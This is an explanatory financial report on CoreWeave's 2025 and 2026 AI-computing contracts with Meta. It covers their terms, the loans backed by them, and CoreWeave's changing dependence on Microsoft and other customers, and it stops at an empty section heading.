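# CoreWeave's $14.2 billion compute contract with Meta, September 2025

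## The agreement: the parties, the amount and the option

In September 2025 Meta Platforms, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, agreed to pay the cloud company CoreWeave up to about $14.2 billion for artificial intelligence (AI) computing capacity. The agreement runs to December 2031 and included an option for Meta to buy more capacity into 2032. Six months later Meta placed a larger order, worth about $21 billion, partly by exercising an option it already held.

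CoreWeave began in New Jersey in 2017 as Atlantic Crypto, which mined the cryptocurrency ethereum on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which developers train and run most large AI models. After the cryptocurrency crash of 2018, the founders began renting out their chips, and in 2019 they renamed the company CoreWeave. It is now the largest of the neoclouds, which mainly rent out GPU computing, unlike general cloud providers such as Amazon or Microsoft. CoreWeave raised $1.5 billion when it listed its shares on the Nasdaq in March 2025, and it has since grown very fast without making a profit. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $3.66 billion, up 168% in a year, and the net loss was $709 million, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026).

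Meta needs computing power on a scale that few companies do, because it develops its own AI models and builds them into its apps and into devices such as its smart glasses. SiliconANGLE's *Meta strikes expanded $14.2B AI infrastructure deal with CoreWeave* (2025) put Meta's planned capital expenditure for 2025 (spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, power equipment and chips) at as much as $72 billion, most of it for AI data centers. Meta was still adding computing power in June 2026, when it signed for about 1.6 gigawatts from Crusoe, another neocloud, according to *Meta signs new AI computing deals with data-centre firm Crusoe* (Stan, 2026).

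### The September 2025 order

Meta was already a CoreWeave customer under a master services agreement dated December 10, 2023, which sets the general terms for everything Meta buys from CoreWeave. Meta buys particular capacity by signing order forms under that agreement, and the $14.2 billion deal is one of them. It covers reserved capacity, which is computing equipment of a stated type and amount that CoreWeave sets aside for one customer's exclusive use.

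CoreWeave and Meta signed the agreement on September 25, 2025, and CoreWeave disclosed it on September 30 in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Meta committed to pay up to approximately $14.2 billion through December 14, 2031, if CoreWeave met the service's delivery and availability requirements. Meta also got an option to materially expand its commitment through 2032 in exchange for additional capacity.

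Some news coverage misstated these terms. Reuters' *CoreWeave Surges 15% as It Signs $14 Billion AI Infrastructure Deal* (2025) reported that Meta had committed to "around" $14.2 billion, but the filing gives that figure as a maximum. SiliconANGLE described the option as a one-year extension ending on December 14, 2032, a date that does not appear in the filing. The option in the filing was for more capacity, so CoreWeave would have to find more chips, power and money if Meta used it, whereas an extension would keep the same machines running for another year.

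In an interview that day, CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told Bloomberg that Meta would get access to GB300 systems, then the latest from the chipmaker Nvidia (*CoreWeave Inks $14 Billion Meta Deal, Highlighting AI Demand*, 2025). Each system fills a server rack and, according to the financial news site Parameter, contains 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. Intrator also said that Meta was a returning customer that had liked CoreWeave's infrastructure "in earlier contracts". Meta did not comment.

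CoreWeave's customer concentration, the share of its revenue or backlog that comes from its largest customers, was extreme. Microsoft alone supplied 71% of revenue in the second quarter of 2025. In remarks quoted in *Meta Inks $14.2B AI Infrastructure Deal With CoreWeave* (Crouse, 2025), Intrator said that investors had marked the company down for this when it listed, and that a contract of this size with Meta would help.

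Investors seem to have welcomed the contract, though reports of the rise in CoreWeave's shares vary with the time of day. Bloomberg reported that the shares rose as much as 15.9% after the market opened. Crouse put the rise at 13%, and SiliconANGLE, writing after the close, reported a gain of more than 11% for the regular session. Meta's shares fell by as much as 1.9%. Parameter put CoreWeave's market value after the jump at $60 billion, which would make an 11% rise worth roughly $6 billion. That is less than half of the contract's face value, which is reasonable because CoreWeave has to spend much of what Meta pays it on chips, power and interest.

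### What the sum means year by year

The $14.2 billion averages about $2.3 billion a year over the roughly 6.2 years from the signing on September 25, 2025 to December 14, 2031. For comparison, CoreWeave's total revenue in 2025 was $5.13 billion.

Meta's bills will be uneven. Contracts of this kind are usually take-or-pay, meaning that the customer owes money for capacity whether or not it uses it, but only once that capacity is available. The investment newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *CoreWeave*, pointed out from the filed text that under the master services agreement Meta pays for services it receives. Much of the equipment for an order this large is typically not yet running at signing. CoreWeave has to buy the racks, install them in buildings with enough power and bring them into service in batches, each of which adds to the bill when it is ready.

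To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose that CoreWeave delivers the capacity at a steady pace over the first two years and that Meta then pays for all of it until the contract ends. For the total to reach $14.2 billion, Meta would have to pay about $2.7 billion a year at full capacity, but only about $0.7 billion for the first year and about $2 billion for the second. The real schedule is not public. A slower start would raise the later bills further, or leave the total below the ceiling if the end date did not move.

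A customer may pay for a service before CoreWeave delivers it, and CoreWeave uses these prepayments to help fund construction. It borrows most of the rest, mainly through delayed draw term loans, which it draws in stages, spends on equipment for particular customer contracts and secures on those contracts. CoreWeave has described one of these loans as designed to match funding to the deployment schedule and useful life of the GPUs. Some of the loans are rated investment grade, which signals a low risk of default and lets CoreWeave borrow more cheaply, even though its own credit rating is well below that.

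CoreWeave includes the Meta order in its backlog long before Meta pays most of the money. Backlog is CoreWeave's own estimate of future revenue under signed contracts, subject to the same proviso about delivery and availability as the order itself. The order came five days before the end of a quarter in which backlog rose from $30 billion to $55.6 billion. Fortune (2025) attributed the increase to contracts with Meta, the ChatGPT developer OpenAI and the French AI startup Poolside. The full $14.2 billion would account for a little over half of it. CoreWeave also prefers to use backlog when it discusses customer concentration. In CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report*, management stressed that no customer made up more than 35% of backlog, down from 85% at the start of the year.

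### The March 2026 order and the exercised option

On March 31, 2026, Meta signed a new order form under the same master services agreement, and the companies announced it on April 9. According to CoreWeave's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), Meta "initially committed" to pay approximately $21 billion, this time without "up to" before the amount. The sum covers new computing capacity through December 20, 2032, and additional capacity through April 10, 2032, which Meta obtained by exercising an existing option under "a previous order form". The payments again depend on delivery and availability, and either side may terminate for cause.

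| | September 2025 order | March 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 25, 2025 | March 31, 2026 |
| Disclosed | September 30, 2025 | April 9, 2026 |
| Amount | Up to about $14.2 billion | About $21 billion |
| End date | December 14, 2031 | December 20, 2032 (new capacity); April 10, 2032 (exercised option) |
| Average per year from signing | About $2.3 billion | About $3.1 billion |
| Hardware named by CoreWeave | Nvidia GB300 | Some early Nvidia Vera Rubin systems |

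CoreWeave does not name the previous order form in the filing. The September 2025 form is the most likely one, because it included an option for additional capacity through 2032 and April 10, 2032 falls within that period. But Meta had placed other orders since 2023, and one of those could also have included an option. CoreWeave does not say how much of the $21 billion is for the option and how much is for the new capacity, so it is impossible to tell how much the option was worth or whether Meta has used all of it.

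CoreWeave (2026) does not mention the option in its press release of the same day, and presents the whole $21 billion as an expanded agreement running through December 2032. According to the release, Meta will use the capacity to scale up inference, which means running trained models to answer users' requests. CoreWeave will spread the equipment over multiple locations and include some of the first installations of Vera Rubin, the Nvidia generation after Blackwell.

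Press reports that put Meta's commitments to CoreWeave at about $35 billion add the two orders, $14.2 billion and $21 billion. This does not double-count the capacity Meta obtained by exercising its option, because the September maximum excluded it. But Meta did not owe the full $35 billion on any one day. The total combines a maximum with an approximate commitment, covers payments over more than seven years, and leaves out whatever Meta ordered between December 2023 and September 2025. If both orders run as planned, their yearly averages add up to about $5.4 billion, slightly more than CoreWeave's entire revenue in 2025.

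### What the companies have not published

Anyone can read the master services agreement, with some passages blacked out, because CoreWeave attached it to the September 2025 filing. The commercial substance of the two orders is another matter. Neither company has published:

- the price per GPU, or per hour of GPU time
- the number of chips or racks
- the data centers that will house them
- the dates on which CoreWeave must deliver each batch

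Later statements by CoreWeave allow a rough estimate of the contract's size in megawatts. On its third-quarter call in November 2026, as Cape Fear Advisors reported, the company gave prices of $20 million to $25 million per megawatt a year for four- and five-year contracts. At those rates, an average of $2.3 billion a year would buy roughly 90 to 115 megawatts, perhaps a twentieth of the more than 1,850 megawatts of active power CoreWeave expected to have at the end of 2026. The price is the weak point in this estimate, because CoreWeave was describing a strong market more than a year after Meta signed. If Meta paid less per megawatt, the contract covers more megawatts.

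The same contract lengths suggest when the capacity will be delivered. If the last batch under the September order ends on December 14, 2031, it would start in December 2026 with a five-year term or December 2027 with a four-year term. For the new capacity in the March order, the equivalent dates are December 2027 and December 2028. This assumes Meta's orders follow CoreWeave's usual pattern, which nobody outside the two companies can confirm.

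No later disclosure states how much capacity CoreWeave has delivered to Meta. The closest evidence is a $4.3 billion loan to buy Nvidia equipment for its Meta contract. CoreWeave set the loan's terms in December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Sets Terms on $4.3 Billion GPU-Backed Loan as Stock Slips* (2026). CoreWeave still planned to deploy that equipment at the time, so some of what Meta had ordered was not yet in service. It is also not public whether the equipment is for the September order, the March order or both.

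## What the contract text and the loans show about who bears the risk

Under the published terms of CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta, Meta bears the risk that it will not need the computing power it ordered, and CoreWeave bears most of the risk of failing to supply it. Intrator and Kevin Salvadori, a Meta vice president, signed the agreement in December 2023. CoreWeave has since borrowed billions of dollars against Meta's orders, so its lenders now share some of CoreWeave's risk.

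The companies wrote the agreement 21 months before the September 2025 order, and it covers everything from hourly use to large reservations. If an order form conflicts with the agreement, the order form prevails (section 15(c)), so the published clauses are defaults that the September order may have changed. The order forms are not public, and section 7(a) makes their terms and prices CoreWeave's confidential information.

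### What each side owes the other

Section 1(q) gives Meta exclusive use of reserved capacity, but CoreWeave owns the equipment throughout (section 6(a)) and keeps the used chips when an order ends. Meta may not rent out the service or transfer its rights without CoreWeave's written approval (section 3(c)). That could complicate Meta's reported plan to sell spare computing power, at least for the part it rents from CoreWeave.

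Under section 12(a), the order form determines when fees for reserved capacity are due. Any take-or-pay obligation on Meta must therefore be in the order form, which outsiders cannot read. Once a fee is due, Meta may not "for any reason" withhold it or offset it against money CoreWeave owes Meta. CoreWeave can suspend the service if Meta pays late. If Meta repeatedly pays late, CoreWeave can terminate without giving it another chance to fix the problem.

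Section 12(a) does not require Meta to pay in full for poor service, because a fee may be reduced before it falls due. The rating agency Morningstar DBRS described deductions when availability falls below set thresholds in its assessment of a loan that CoreWeave took out in March 2026. The investment newsletter article *Sell-Side Has CRWV Wrong* quotes that assessment and says the thresholds are blacked out in the filed contract.

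Neither side may cancel simply because its plans have changed. Under section 11(b), either side may terminate if the other enters bankruptcy or similar proceedings, or if the other commits a material breach and fails to cure it within a set number of days, which CoreWeave blacked out. Section 15(e) adds one more exit by letting either side terminate if one of its direct competitors takes over the other. Meta could leave, for example, if a rival developer of AI models bought CoreWeave.

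Section 15(b) covers force majeure, meaning events beyond CoreWeave's reasonable control. Besides floods, strikes and acts of government, the list includes a "regional shortage of adequate power", a real possibility for a company building data centers as fast as it can. CoreWeave is not liable for delays these events cause. If the delay lasts long enough, Meta may terminate and recover all its prepaid fees. After another set period, Meta may stop paying for the services it is not getting until CoreWeave fully restores them. The lengths of both periods are redacted, but the wording implies that Meta keeps paying for missing services during the first days or weeks of such an outage.

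Customers do use force majeure clauses. In September 2026 Oracle sent a force majeure notice to the developer of a New Mexico data center campus, seeking to defer payments if the campus was not ready in 2028, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Cape Fear Advisors. Oracle said such a notice does not by itself establish a delay. OpenAI's agreement with CoreWeave lets OpenAI end an order after a force majeure delay of only 30 days.

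If CoreWeave fails to perform, Meta can claim only limited compensation. Section 9(a) caps each side's total liability at a redacted amount, but the cap does not limit the fees Meta owes. Section 9(b) rules out claims for lost profits and for "cover", the extra cost of buying a substitute.

### An invented example of termination

Suppose Meta's orders have $10 billion in fees remaining, Meta has prepaid $1 billion of that, and CoreWeave could resell the capacity for $6 billion. These figures are invented, but the rules come from section 11(c).

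If Meta commits a breach and CoreWeave terminates, Meta owes all the remaining fees, less its prepayment and whatever CoreWeave recovers:

$10 billion − $1 billion − $6 billion = $3 billion

CoreWeave ends up with the full $10 billion, from one source or another. If computing had become so cheap that the capacity sold for only $2 billion, Meta would owe $7 billion. So Meta bears the risk of falling prices as long as CoreWeave meets its obligations under the contract.

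The parties could dispute whether to deduct rent from a new customer, because the contract deducts revenue from "transfers or sales" of the servers and does not expressly mention such rent. If rent were not deducted, and CoreWeave earned the $6 billion that way, Meta would owe $9 billion.

If CoreWeave breaches the contract and Meta terminates, CoreWeave refunds the $1 billion Meta has prepaid but not used, and Meta never pays the other $9 billion. CoreWeave can resell the capacity for $6 billion, which is $4 billion less than it would have earned from Meta. Meta has to find computing power elsewhere, and if that costs $12 billion, Meta probably bears the extra $2 billion.

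Meta may also have trouble collecting the refund. Cape Fear Advisors pointed out that CoreWeave may already have spent much of the cash on construction by the time it owes the refund. Under section 12(a), Meta cannot deduct the refund from fees due on its other orders. Whether Meta has prepaid anything under the September order is not public.

When CoreWeave calls Meta's $14.2 billion "committed", it means Meta cannot back out if its plans change or computing gets cheaper. CoreWeave also says the payments depend on delivery and availability, so Meta has not promised to pay unconditionally. Some customers come closer to promising that. SpaceX, for example, leases GPUs from a company managed by the investment firm Apollo and reportedly has to pay even if the equipment fails. A similar promise in Meta's order form would be hard to reconcile with CoreWeave's statement.

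### How CoreWeave borrows against the contract

The 2023 agreement already provided for CoreWeave to borrow against Meta's orders. Neither company may assign its rights without the other's consent, but section 15(e) makes it unreasonable for Meta to refuse an assignment to a CoreWeave affiliate "for the purpose of financing an Order Form". The affiliate only has to pass Meta's checks on new suppliers.

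CoreWeave sets up a separate company to borrow the money, and lenders take security over that company's assets, including the chips and the income from the customer contract. CoreWeave's *Form 8-K* (2026) sets out the terms of the March 2026 loan to one such company, CoreWeave Compute Acquisition Co. VIII. The company can draw up to $8.5 billion in stages until June 2027 and must repay it by March 31, 2032. It pays a fee of 0.5% a year on money it has not yet drawn, which is much less than the full interest it would pay on cash sitting idle during construction.

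The borrower must pay its lenders what they are due before it passes any cash up to CoreWeave. From mid-2027, its cash flow must be at least 1.15 times its interest and principal payments. DBRS expected a ratio of 1.20. If both figures use the same definition, cash flow about 4% lower than DBRS expected would breach the requirement, and cash flow about 17% lower would only cover the payments to lenders, leaving nothing for CoreWeave.

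Lenders can also stop the borrowing company from passing cash to CoreWeave before the borrowing company misses a loan payment. *Sell-Side Has CRWV Wrong* quotes two triggers for this from the credit agreement: a material breach that gives either side the right to terminate under section 11b of the customer's master services agreement, and the bankruptcy of CoreWeave itself. The article argues for betting against CoreWeave's unsecured debt, so its quotations from the contract deserve more weight than its forecasts.

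CoreWeave itself guarantees the March loan only against specified "bad acts". According to the same article, these include fraud, misappropriation and putting the borrower into voluntary bankruptcy, but not late installation. If the chips arrive late or work badly, the lenders can seek repayment from the borrowing company but not from the rest of CoreWeave.

### The two loans linked to Meta

Moody's rated the March loan A3 and DBRS rated it A (low), making it the first of its kind to get an investment-grade rating. CoreWeave said it could borrow about $7.5 billion at first and the full $8.5 billion once the equipment was running stably. The company identified the customer only as a "leading AI enterprise".

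Press reports tie the March loan to the September order, but CoreWeave has not confirmed the link. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026) reported that Meta contracts worth at least $19 billion backed the debt. Bloomberg had described the two parts of this sum in February. According to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Seeks $8.5B Loan as AI Infrastructure Debt Piles Up* (2026), they were the September 2025 order, worth up to $14.2 billion, and a separate agreement of early 2026 worth more than $5 billion. Asianet Newsable's *CoreWeave Plans to Raise $8.5 Billion in a Deal Backed by Meta* gave the same account but relied on the same Bloomberg report, so it is not independent confirmation.

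The agreement worth more than $5 billion predates the $21 billion order of March 31, so Meta's total commitments may exceed the usually cited figure of about $35 billion, unless the later order replaced it. The earlier agreement could also be the "previous order form" whose option Meta exercised in March.

In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that CoreWeave was preparing a second loan, of about $4.5 billion, backed by chips and a Meta contract. By November 30 the amount was $4.3 billion and the proposed interest rate was 3.25 percentage points above a benchmark, according to Voltgrid News' *CoreWeave Reportedly Markets $4.3B GPU Loan Tied to Meta Contract* (2026). Investors were keen, and EconoTimes reported that CoreWeave made the deadline for orders five hours earlier.

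*认购订单超100亿美元！CoreWeave(CRWV.US)完成43.5亿美元贷款，凭Meta合同与AI芯片担保获投资级定价* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, reported on December 4 that CoreWeave had completed the sale of the loan. The final amount was $4.35 billion over six years, at 3 percentage points above the benchmark, and orders exceeded $10 billion. CoreWeave announced the closing of the March loan in a Form 8-K, but no such filing for the second loan had appeared by early December. Investors therefore appear to have agreed to lend, but the formal closing is unconfirmed.

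The money will go from an escrow account towards Nvidia GPUs for a data center in Dalton, Georgia, which CoreWeave operates with Core Scientific. Dalton is therefore at least one location for Meta's capacity. No public document names the order the equipment is for, but it is more likely to be the March 2026 order than the September one. A six-year loan made in December 2026 would end at about the same time as the March order, in December 2032, and a year after the September order. CoreWeave also said that the $8.5 billion loan met its financing needs for the services it had already contracted to deliver.

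### What the interest rates show

CoreWeave's balance sheet showed about $46.9 billion of debt at the end of September 2026, according to *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026). 金融界 reported about $42.7 billion without explaining what that included. Interest cost CoreWeave $846 million in the third quarter, four times its operating income of $207 million.

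Most investors would therefore want a high return for lending to CoreWeave without security. Cape Fear Advisors compared three yields from November 2026, a yield being the annual return to an investor who buys at the current price and gets paid in full:

| Debt | Yield | What investors rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's five-year notes | 5.85% | Meta's general ability to pay |
| New CoreWeave loan linked to Meta | 7% to 7.5% (expected) | Chips, the Meta contract and first claim on the cash |
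| CoreWeave's notes due 2031 | 17.9% | CoreWeave's general ability to pay |

The notes due in 2031 pay interest of 9.75% a year. CoreWeave sold some of them earlier in 2026 at 102 cents on the dollar, according to a filing reproduced by Boardroom Alpha. Their price had since fallen to about 74 cents, which raised their yield well above 9.75%. Dina reported that CoreWeave did not intend to issue more unsecured debt of this kind through 2027 at current yields. That makes loans tied to customer contracts more important to the company.

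The new loan was expected to cost 1.15 to 1.65 points more than Meta's notes and more than 10 points less than CoreWeave's. The pricing alone doesn't show that lenders were treating the loan almost as a debt of Meta's, because they also had chips as collateral, first claim on the cash and gradual repayment of the principal, none of which holders of the unsecured notes have.

CoreWeave's other loans help separate these effects. In May 2026 it borrowed $3.1 billion against contracts with two customers that lacked investment-grade ratings. Friedman, in *CoreWeave Issued Yet More Debt*, noted that this loan had the same basic structure and lead banks as the March loan but cost 2.25 points more. CoreWeave also guaranteed the May loan, which should have lowered its rate, so the customers' weaker credit may have added more than 2.25 points. Still, if the difference was similar in November, the customer's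 credit would explain only about a fifth of the 10-point gap between the new loan and CoreWeave's notes. Collateral, seniority and early repayment would explain most of the rest. This is a rough estimate, because by November investors were much more worried about CoreWeave than they had been in May.

The length of the contracts also seems to matter. The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026) reports that CoreWeave paid 5.5 percentage points over the benchmark rate for a $2.6 billion loan in August. That loan lasts about five years, but the contracts behind it average about three, so lenders also depend on CoreWeave finding new customers for the equipment.

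### How far Meta's name protects lenders

The loans are arguably safe because Meta can easily afford its bills and, under the published terms, cannot cancel at will. Investors evidently agreed, offering more than $10 billion for a $4.35 billion loan, even though the price of CoreWeave's own debt reflected serious doubts about the company.

Cape Fear Advisors replied that Meta's ability to pay is of limited use if CoreWeave does not deliver. A lender to Meta only needs Meta to stay solvent, while a lender to CoreWeave's borrowing company also needs CoreWeave to install the chips, power them and keep them running for years. Meta could remove this risk by guaranteeing the loan or promising to pay regardless of delivery, but there is no public evidence that it has done either.

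The reply is right about the contract, but that does not make the loans unsafe. DBRS considered the risks of delivery and outages and still rated the March loan A (low). It called the availability thresholds "highly achievable" and found that the borrower could lose some income and still pay its debts. CoreWeave would lose its share of the cash before the lenders lost theirs, which protects them but makes unsecured lending to CoreWeave riskier.

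Late deliveries have already affected another CoreWeave loan, which depends on a contract with OpenAI. At the end of 2025, the lenders agreed to postpone a test of the borrower's cash flow until October 2027, and CoreWeave told investors that the change matched the loan to the new delivery schedule. A similar delay is a more realistic danger to the Meta loans than Meta refusing to pay. As of late November 2026, CoreWeave said it was complying with its loan terms, and it had disclosed no refund or termination by any customer.

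## What CoreWeave's accounts show about its dependence on Microsoft

CoreWeave depends much less on Microsoft than it did when Meta placed the $14.2 billion order. Microsoft supplied 71% of CoreWeave's revenue in the second quarter of 2025 and most likely 24% in the third quarter of 2026. Microsoft's spending stayed at about $0.9 billion a quarter, so its share fell because other customers spent more. Meta accounts for a large part of the contracts CoreWeave has signed since mid-2025, but probably still for less than a tenth of its revenue.

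### Why relying on one customer is risky

When CoreWeave filed to go public in March 2025, the first risk it described to investors was its reliance on a few customers, according to Fortune (2025). Microsoft accounted for 62% of its 2024 revenue, and a second, unnamed customer accounted for another 15%. Intrator later acknowledged that investors had valued the company lower because of this reliance.

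A customer that provides most of a company's revenue can demand lower prices when its contract comes up for renewal, because losing that customer would badly damage the company. CoreWeave is especially vulnerable because its rent obligations last longer than its customer contracts. In its filing for the first quarter of 2026, CoreWeave (2026) reported that its operating leases, which include its data centers, had an average of 11 years left, and that it expected to earn all of its contracted revenue within seven years. To cover the later rent, it will need customers to renew their contracts or new customers to replace them.

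In its annual report for 2025, CoreWeave (2026) warned that its largest customers might build their own infrastructure, redesign their systems to need less from CoreWeave, or not renew their contracts. Relying on one customer can also make borrowing more expensive, since lenders have to consider what would happen if that customer left.

Microsoft's share of CoreWeave's revenue and its share of the backlog both measure this reliance, but they can differ widely because revenue reflects capacity that is already running, while backlog reflects signed contracts.

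### Microsoft's share of revenue

US accounting rules require companies to disclose when a customer supplies 10% or more of revenue, but don't require them to name it. CoreWeave names Microsoft in its annual report as the source of about 67% of its revenue in 2025, a higher share than in 2024, and says that no other customer reached 10% in 2025.

CoreWeave's quarterly filings identify customers only by letter. *Customer Concentration, Explained* (Sean, 2026) reproduces the filings' figures for the second and third quarters of 2026. The dollar amounts below are the percentages multiplied by CoreWeave's revenue.

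| Quarter | Total revenue | Microsoft (2025) or Customer A (2026) | Customer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $0.98 billion | 72% ($0.71 billion) | Under 10% |
| Q2 2025 | $1.21 billion | 71% ($0.86 billion) | – |
| Q3 2025 | $1.37 billion | 67% ($0.91 billion) | Under 10% |
| Q4 2025 (estimate) | $1.57 billion | About 60% ($0.95 billion) | – |
| Q1 2026 | $2.08 billion | 45% ($0.94 billion) | 20% ($0.42 billion) |
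| Q2 2026 | $2.58 billion | 36% ($0.93 billion) | 26% ($0.67 billion) |
| Q3 2026 | $3.66 billion | 24% ($0.88 billion) | 30% ($1.10 billion) |

The estimate for the fourth quarter of 2025 is CoreWeave's full-year revenue from Microsoft minus its revenue from Microsoft in the first nine months.

It is an inference that Customer A is still Microsoft in 2026, because CoreWeave warns that the same letter may refer to different customers in different periods. Sean therefore declined to treat the 67% customer of September 2025 and the 24% customer of September 2026 as the same company.

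Each letter probably refers to the same customer across these filings. Each filing compares the current quarter with the same quarter of the previous year in a single row, and the comparison would be meaningless if the row switched customers halfway. The nine-month totals also show that the letters were not reassigned during 2026. Customer A's three quarterly amounts add up to $2.74 billion, or 33% of revenue for the nine months, which matches the share in the third-quarter filing. The same check works for Customer B, at 26%.

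Customer B, not Microsoft, was therefore the customer that supplied 30% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Although that share was smaller than Microsoft's 71% in the second quarter of 2025, it represented more business. Customer B paid $1.10 billion in its quarter, and Microsoft paid $0.86 billion in the earlier one.

### Customer B is probably not Meta

CoreWeave has not said who Customer B is, but its explanations of revenue growth make Meta unlikely. Revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $1.1 billion higher than a year earlier. CoreWeave attributed about 38% of the increase, or $0.42 billion, to existing customers and the rest to new ones. Growth in revenue from Microsoft would account for about $0.23 billion of the existing customers' share, leaving about $0.19 billion. Revenue from Customer B grew by at least $0.3 billion. Unless other existing customers cut their spending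 sharply, CoreWeave must have counted Customer B as new, whereas Meta had been a customer since 2023.

By the third quarter of 2026, existing customers accounted for about 90% of the growth over the previous year. Customer B accounted for far more growth than the other 10%, so it must have become a customer by September 2025. OpenAI signed a master services agreement with CoreWeave in May 2025, which fits these dates, but another company might fit them too.

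If Meta is neither Customer A nor Customer B, it accounted for less than 10% of CoreWeave's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or under $366 million. The September 2025 order alone averages about $570 million a quarter over its life. Much of the capacity Meta ordered was therefore probably not yet in service a year after signing. Consistent with this, CoreWeave was still borrowing to buy equipment for Meta in December 2026.

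### Meta's part in the backlog

CoreWeave's backlog more than quadrupled in 15 months, from $30.1 billion in June 2025, as Particle News reported, to $132.5 billion in September 2026, according to Dina. The backlog shrinks as CoreWeave delivers services, so the value of new contracts in a quarter is roughly the rise in backlog plus that quarter's revenue. Changes to existing contracts also affect the backlog.

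| End of quarter | Backlog | Approximate new contracts in the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | $30.1 billion | – |
| September 2025 | $55.6 billion | $27 billion |
| December 2025 | $66.8 billion | $13 billion |
| March 2026 | $99.4 billion | $35 billion |
| June 2026 | $104.2 billion | $7 billion |
| September 2026 | $132.5 billion | $32 billion |

Meta's September 2025 order, at its full $14.2 billion, equaled about 47% of CoreWeave's backlog at the end of June. It made up about 26% of the larger backlog at the end of September. OpenAI's order that month, worth up to $6.5 billion, was less than half as large.

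CoreWeave expected to earn only 36% of the contracted revenue it had at the end of March 2026 over the following two years.

### The 35% claim and OpenAI's contracts

On CoreWeave's November 2025 earnings call, management said that no customer made up more than 35% of its backlog and that customers with investment-grade ratings made up more than 60%, according to a summary by Alpha Spread. At the start of that year, one customer had made up 85% of the backlog. That customer was most likely Microsoft, by far CoreWeave's largest source of revenue at the time.

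OpenAI's contracts seem to exceed the 35% limit. Their total value was about $22.4 billion after the September order, or 40% of the $55.6 billion backlog, and 35% would be $19.5 billion. Revenue that CoreWeave had already earned from OpenAI explains little of the $2.9 billion difference, because OpenAI accounted for less than 10% of CoreWeave's 2025 revenue, or at most about $0.5 billion.

More likely, CoreWeave counts the contracts at less than their maximum value. In March 2026, $98.8 billion of its $99.4 billion backlog consisted of what accountants call remaining performance obligations. CoreWeave calculates these after subtracting its estimates of credits for poor service, revenue lost to delivery delays, and capacity that it has the right to resell. These deductions could bring OpenAI's share below 35%, but outsiders cannot check because CoreWeave does not publish its backlog by customer.

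OpenAI had probably overtaken Microsoft in CoreWeave's backlog before Meta signed. Excluding the September order, OpenAI's contracts came to about $15.9 billion, or 53% of the June 2025 backlog. Microsoft supplied 71% of revenue in the quarter ending that month. CoreWeave thus depended heavily on Microsoft for current income and on OpenAI for future income.

Meta's order made CoreWeave's backlog less dependent on a single customer. Without it, the September 2025 backlog would have been $41.4 billion, and a customer with $19.5 billion of contracts would have made up 47% of it instead of 35%.

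Meta's later orders probably made it the largest customer in CoreWeave's backlog by March 2026. In its results for the first quarter of 2026, CoreWeave reported "multiple new agreements with Meta", including the $21 billion March order. This supports Bloomberg's account of a separate agreement earlier in the year, worth more than $5 billion. At full value, the September and March orders equaled 35% of the March 2026 backlog, or about 40% with the separate agreement, compared with about 23% for OpenAI's contracts. These shares are somewhat too high because CoreWeave had already delivered part of the capacity.

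By September 2026 the same Meta orders equaled only 27% to 30% of the backlog, because CoreWeave had signed so much other business. CoreWeave's *2Q26 Results* (2026) reports more than $25 billion of net new commitments from early in the third quarter but does not name the customers. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also signed a multi-year agreement in 2026, but CoreWeave did not give its value when it reported the deal, so Anthropic cannot be ranked against Meta and OpenAI.

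### Prepayments and the $1.3 billion reclassification

Dina reported that in November 2026 CoreWeave expected about $9 billion in customer prepayments and deposits over the next three months. That is more than its revenue for the first nine months of the year. If most of this money comes from a few large customers, CoreWeave depends on them for cash well before it records revenue from them.

In the first quarter of 2026, CoreWeave moved $1.3 billion from deferred revenue to customer liabilities, which rose from $137 million to about $1.47 billion. Deferred revenue is money for services that a company still has to deliver, whereas a customer liability is often money that it may have to give back. The change has therefore raised the question of whether some contracts can now be canceled.

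CoreWeave discloses the $1.3 billion move in its note on revenue but gives no reason and names no customer, so the note provides no basis for linking the money to Meta. The change could reflect a customer gaining the right to cancel, a planned refund or a renegotiated contract.

### Whether the diversification is real

A skeptic could argue that CoreWeave has replaced one giant customer with a few. Two customers supplied 54% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Meta and OpenAI together may have made up around 60% of the backlog in September 2025. These companies all buy computing power for AI, so a fall in AI demand could lead several of them to cut back at once. CoreWeave expects this concentration to continue because its contracts with its largest customers run for years.

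The change is still substantial. In the third quarter of 2026, customers that each supplied less than 10% of revenue together brought in 46% of it, or $1.68 billion. There must have been at least five of them, and their combined spending exceeded CoreWeave's total revenue in the same quarter a year earlier.

Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of each customer's share. Dividing 1 by that sum gives the number of equal-sized customers that would produce the same concentration. For CoreWeave, this number rose from about two in the third quarter of 2025 to between five and seven a year later. The later figure is a range because the exact shares of customers below 10% are unknown.

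CoreWeave's risk depends on its customers' ability to pay as well as their number. Microsoft and Meta are both much more creditworthy than most AI startups, although Meta also builds its own data centers and could become a competitor. Adding Meta therefore spread CoreWeave's risk without lowering the average creditworthiness of its customers. Adding OpenAI also spread the risk, but OpenAI relies more on outside investors. Lenders charged CoreWeave more for a loan backed by customers without investment-grade ratings.

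In early 2026, AI companies without such ratings made up less than 30% of backlog. If that share applies to the March total, they accounted for less than about $30 billion, and OpenAI's contracts at full value would make up three-quarters of that maximum. So most of the backlog came from stronger customers, but the rest depended heavily on OpenAI. CoreWeave added more than $25 billion of commitments in the summer, so the proportions may have changed since.

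On balance, CoreWeave has diversified its customer base, though more in revenue than in backlog. Meta's September 2025 order helped mainly by reducing OpenAI's share of future revenue. Microsoft's share of revenue has fallen so far more because of Customer B and the many smaller customers than because of Meta's order.

Losing Microsoft could still seriously harm CoreWeave. Microsoft probably paid it $880 million in the third quarter of 2026, more than four times CoreWeave's operating income of $207 million. If the machines Microsoft uses stood idle, CoreWeave would save some money on electricity, but it would still owe rent on the buildings and interest on its loans while it looked for another customer.

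## What Meta's spending shows about owning and renting

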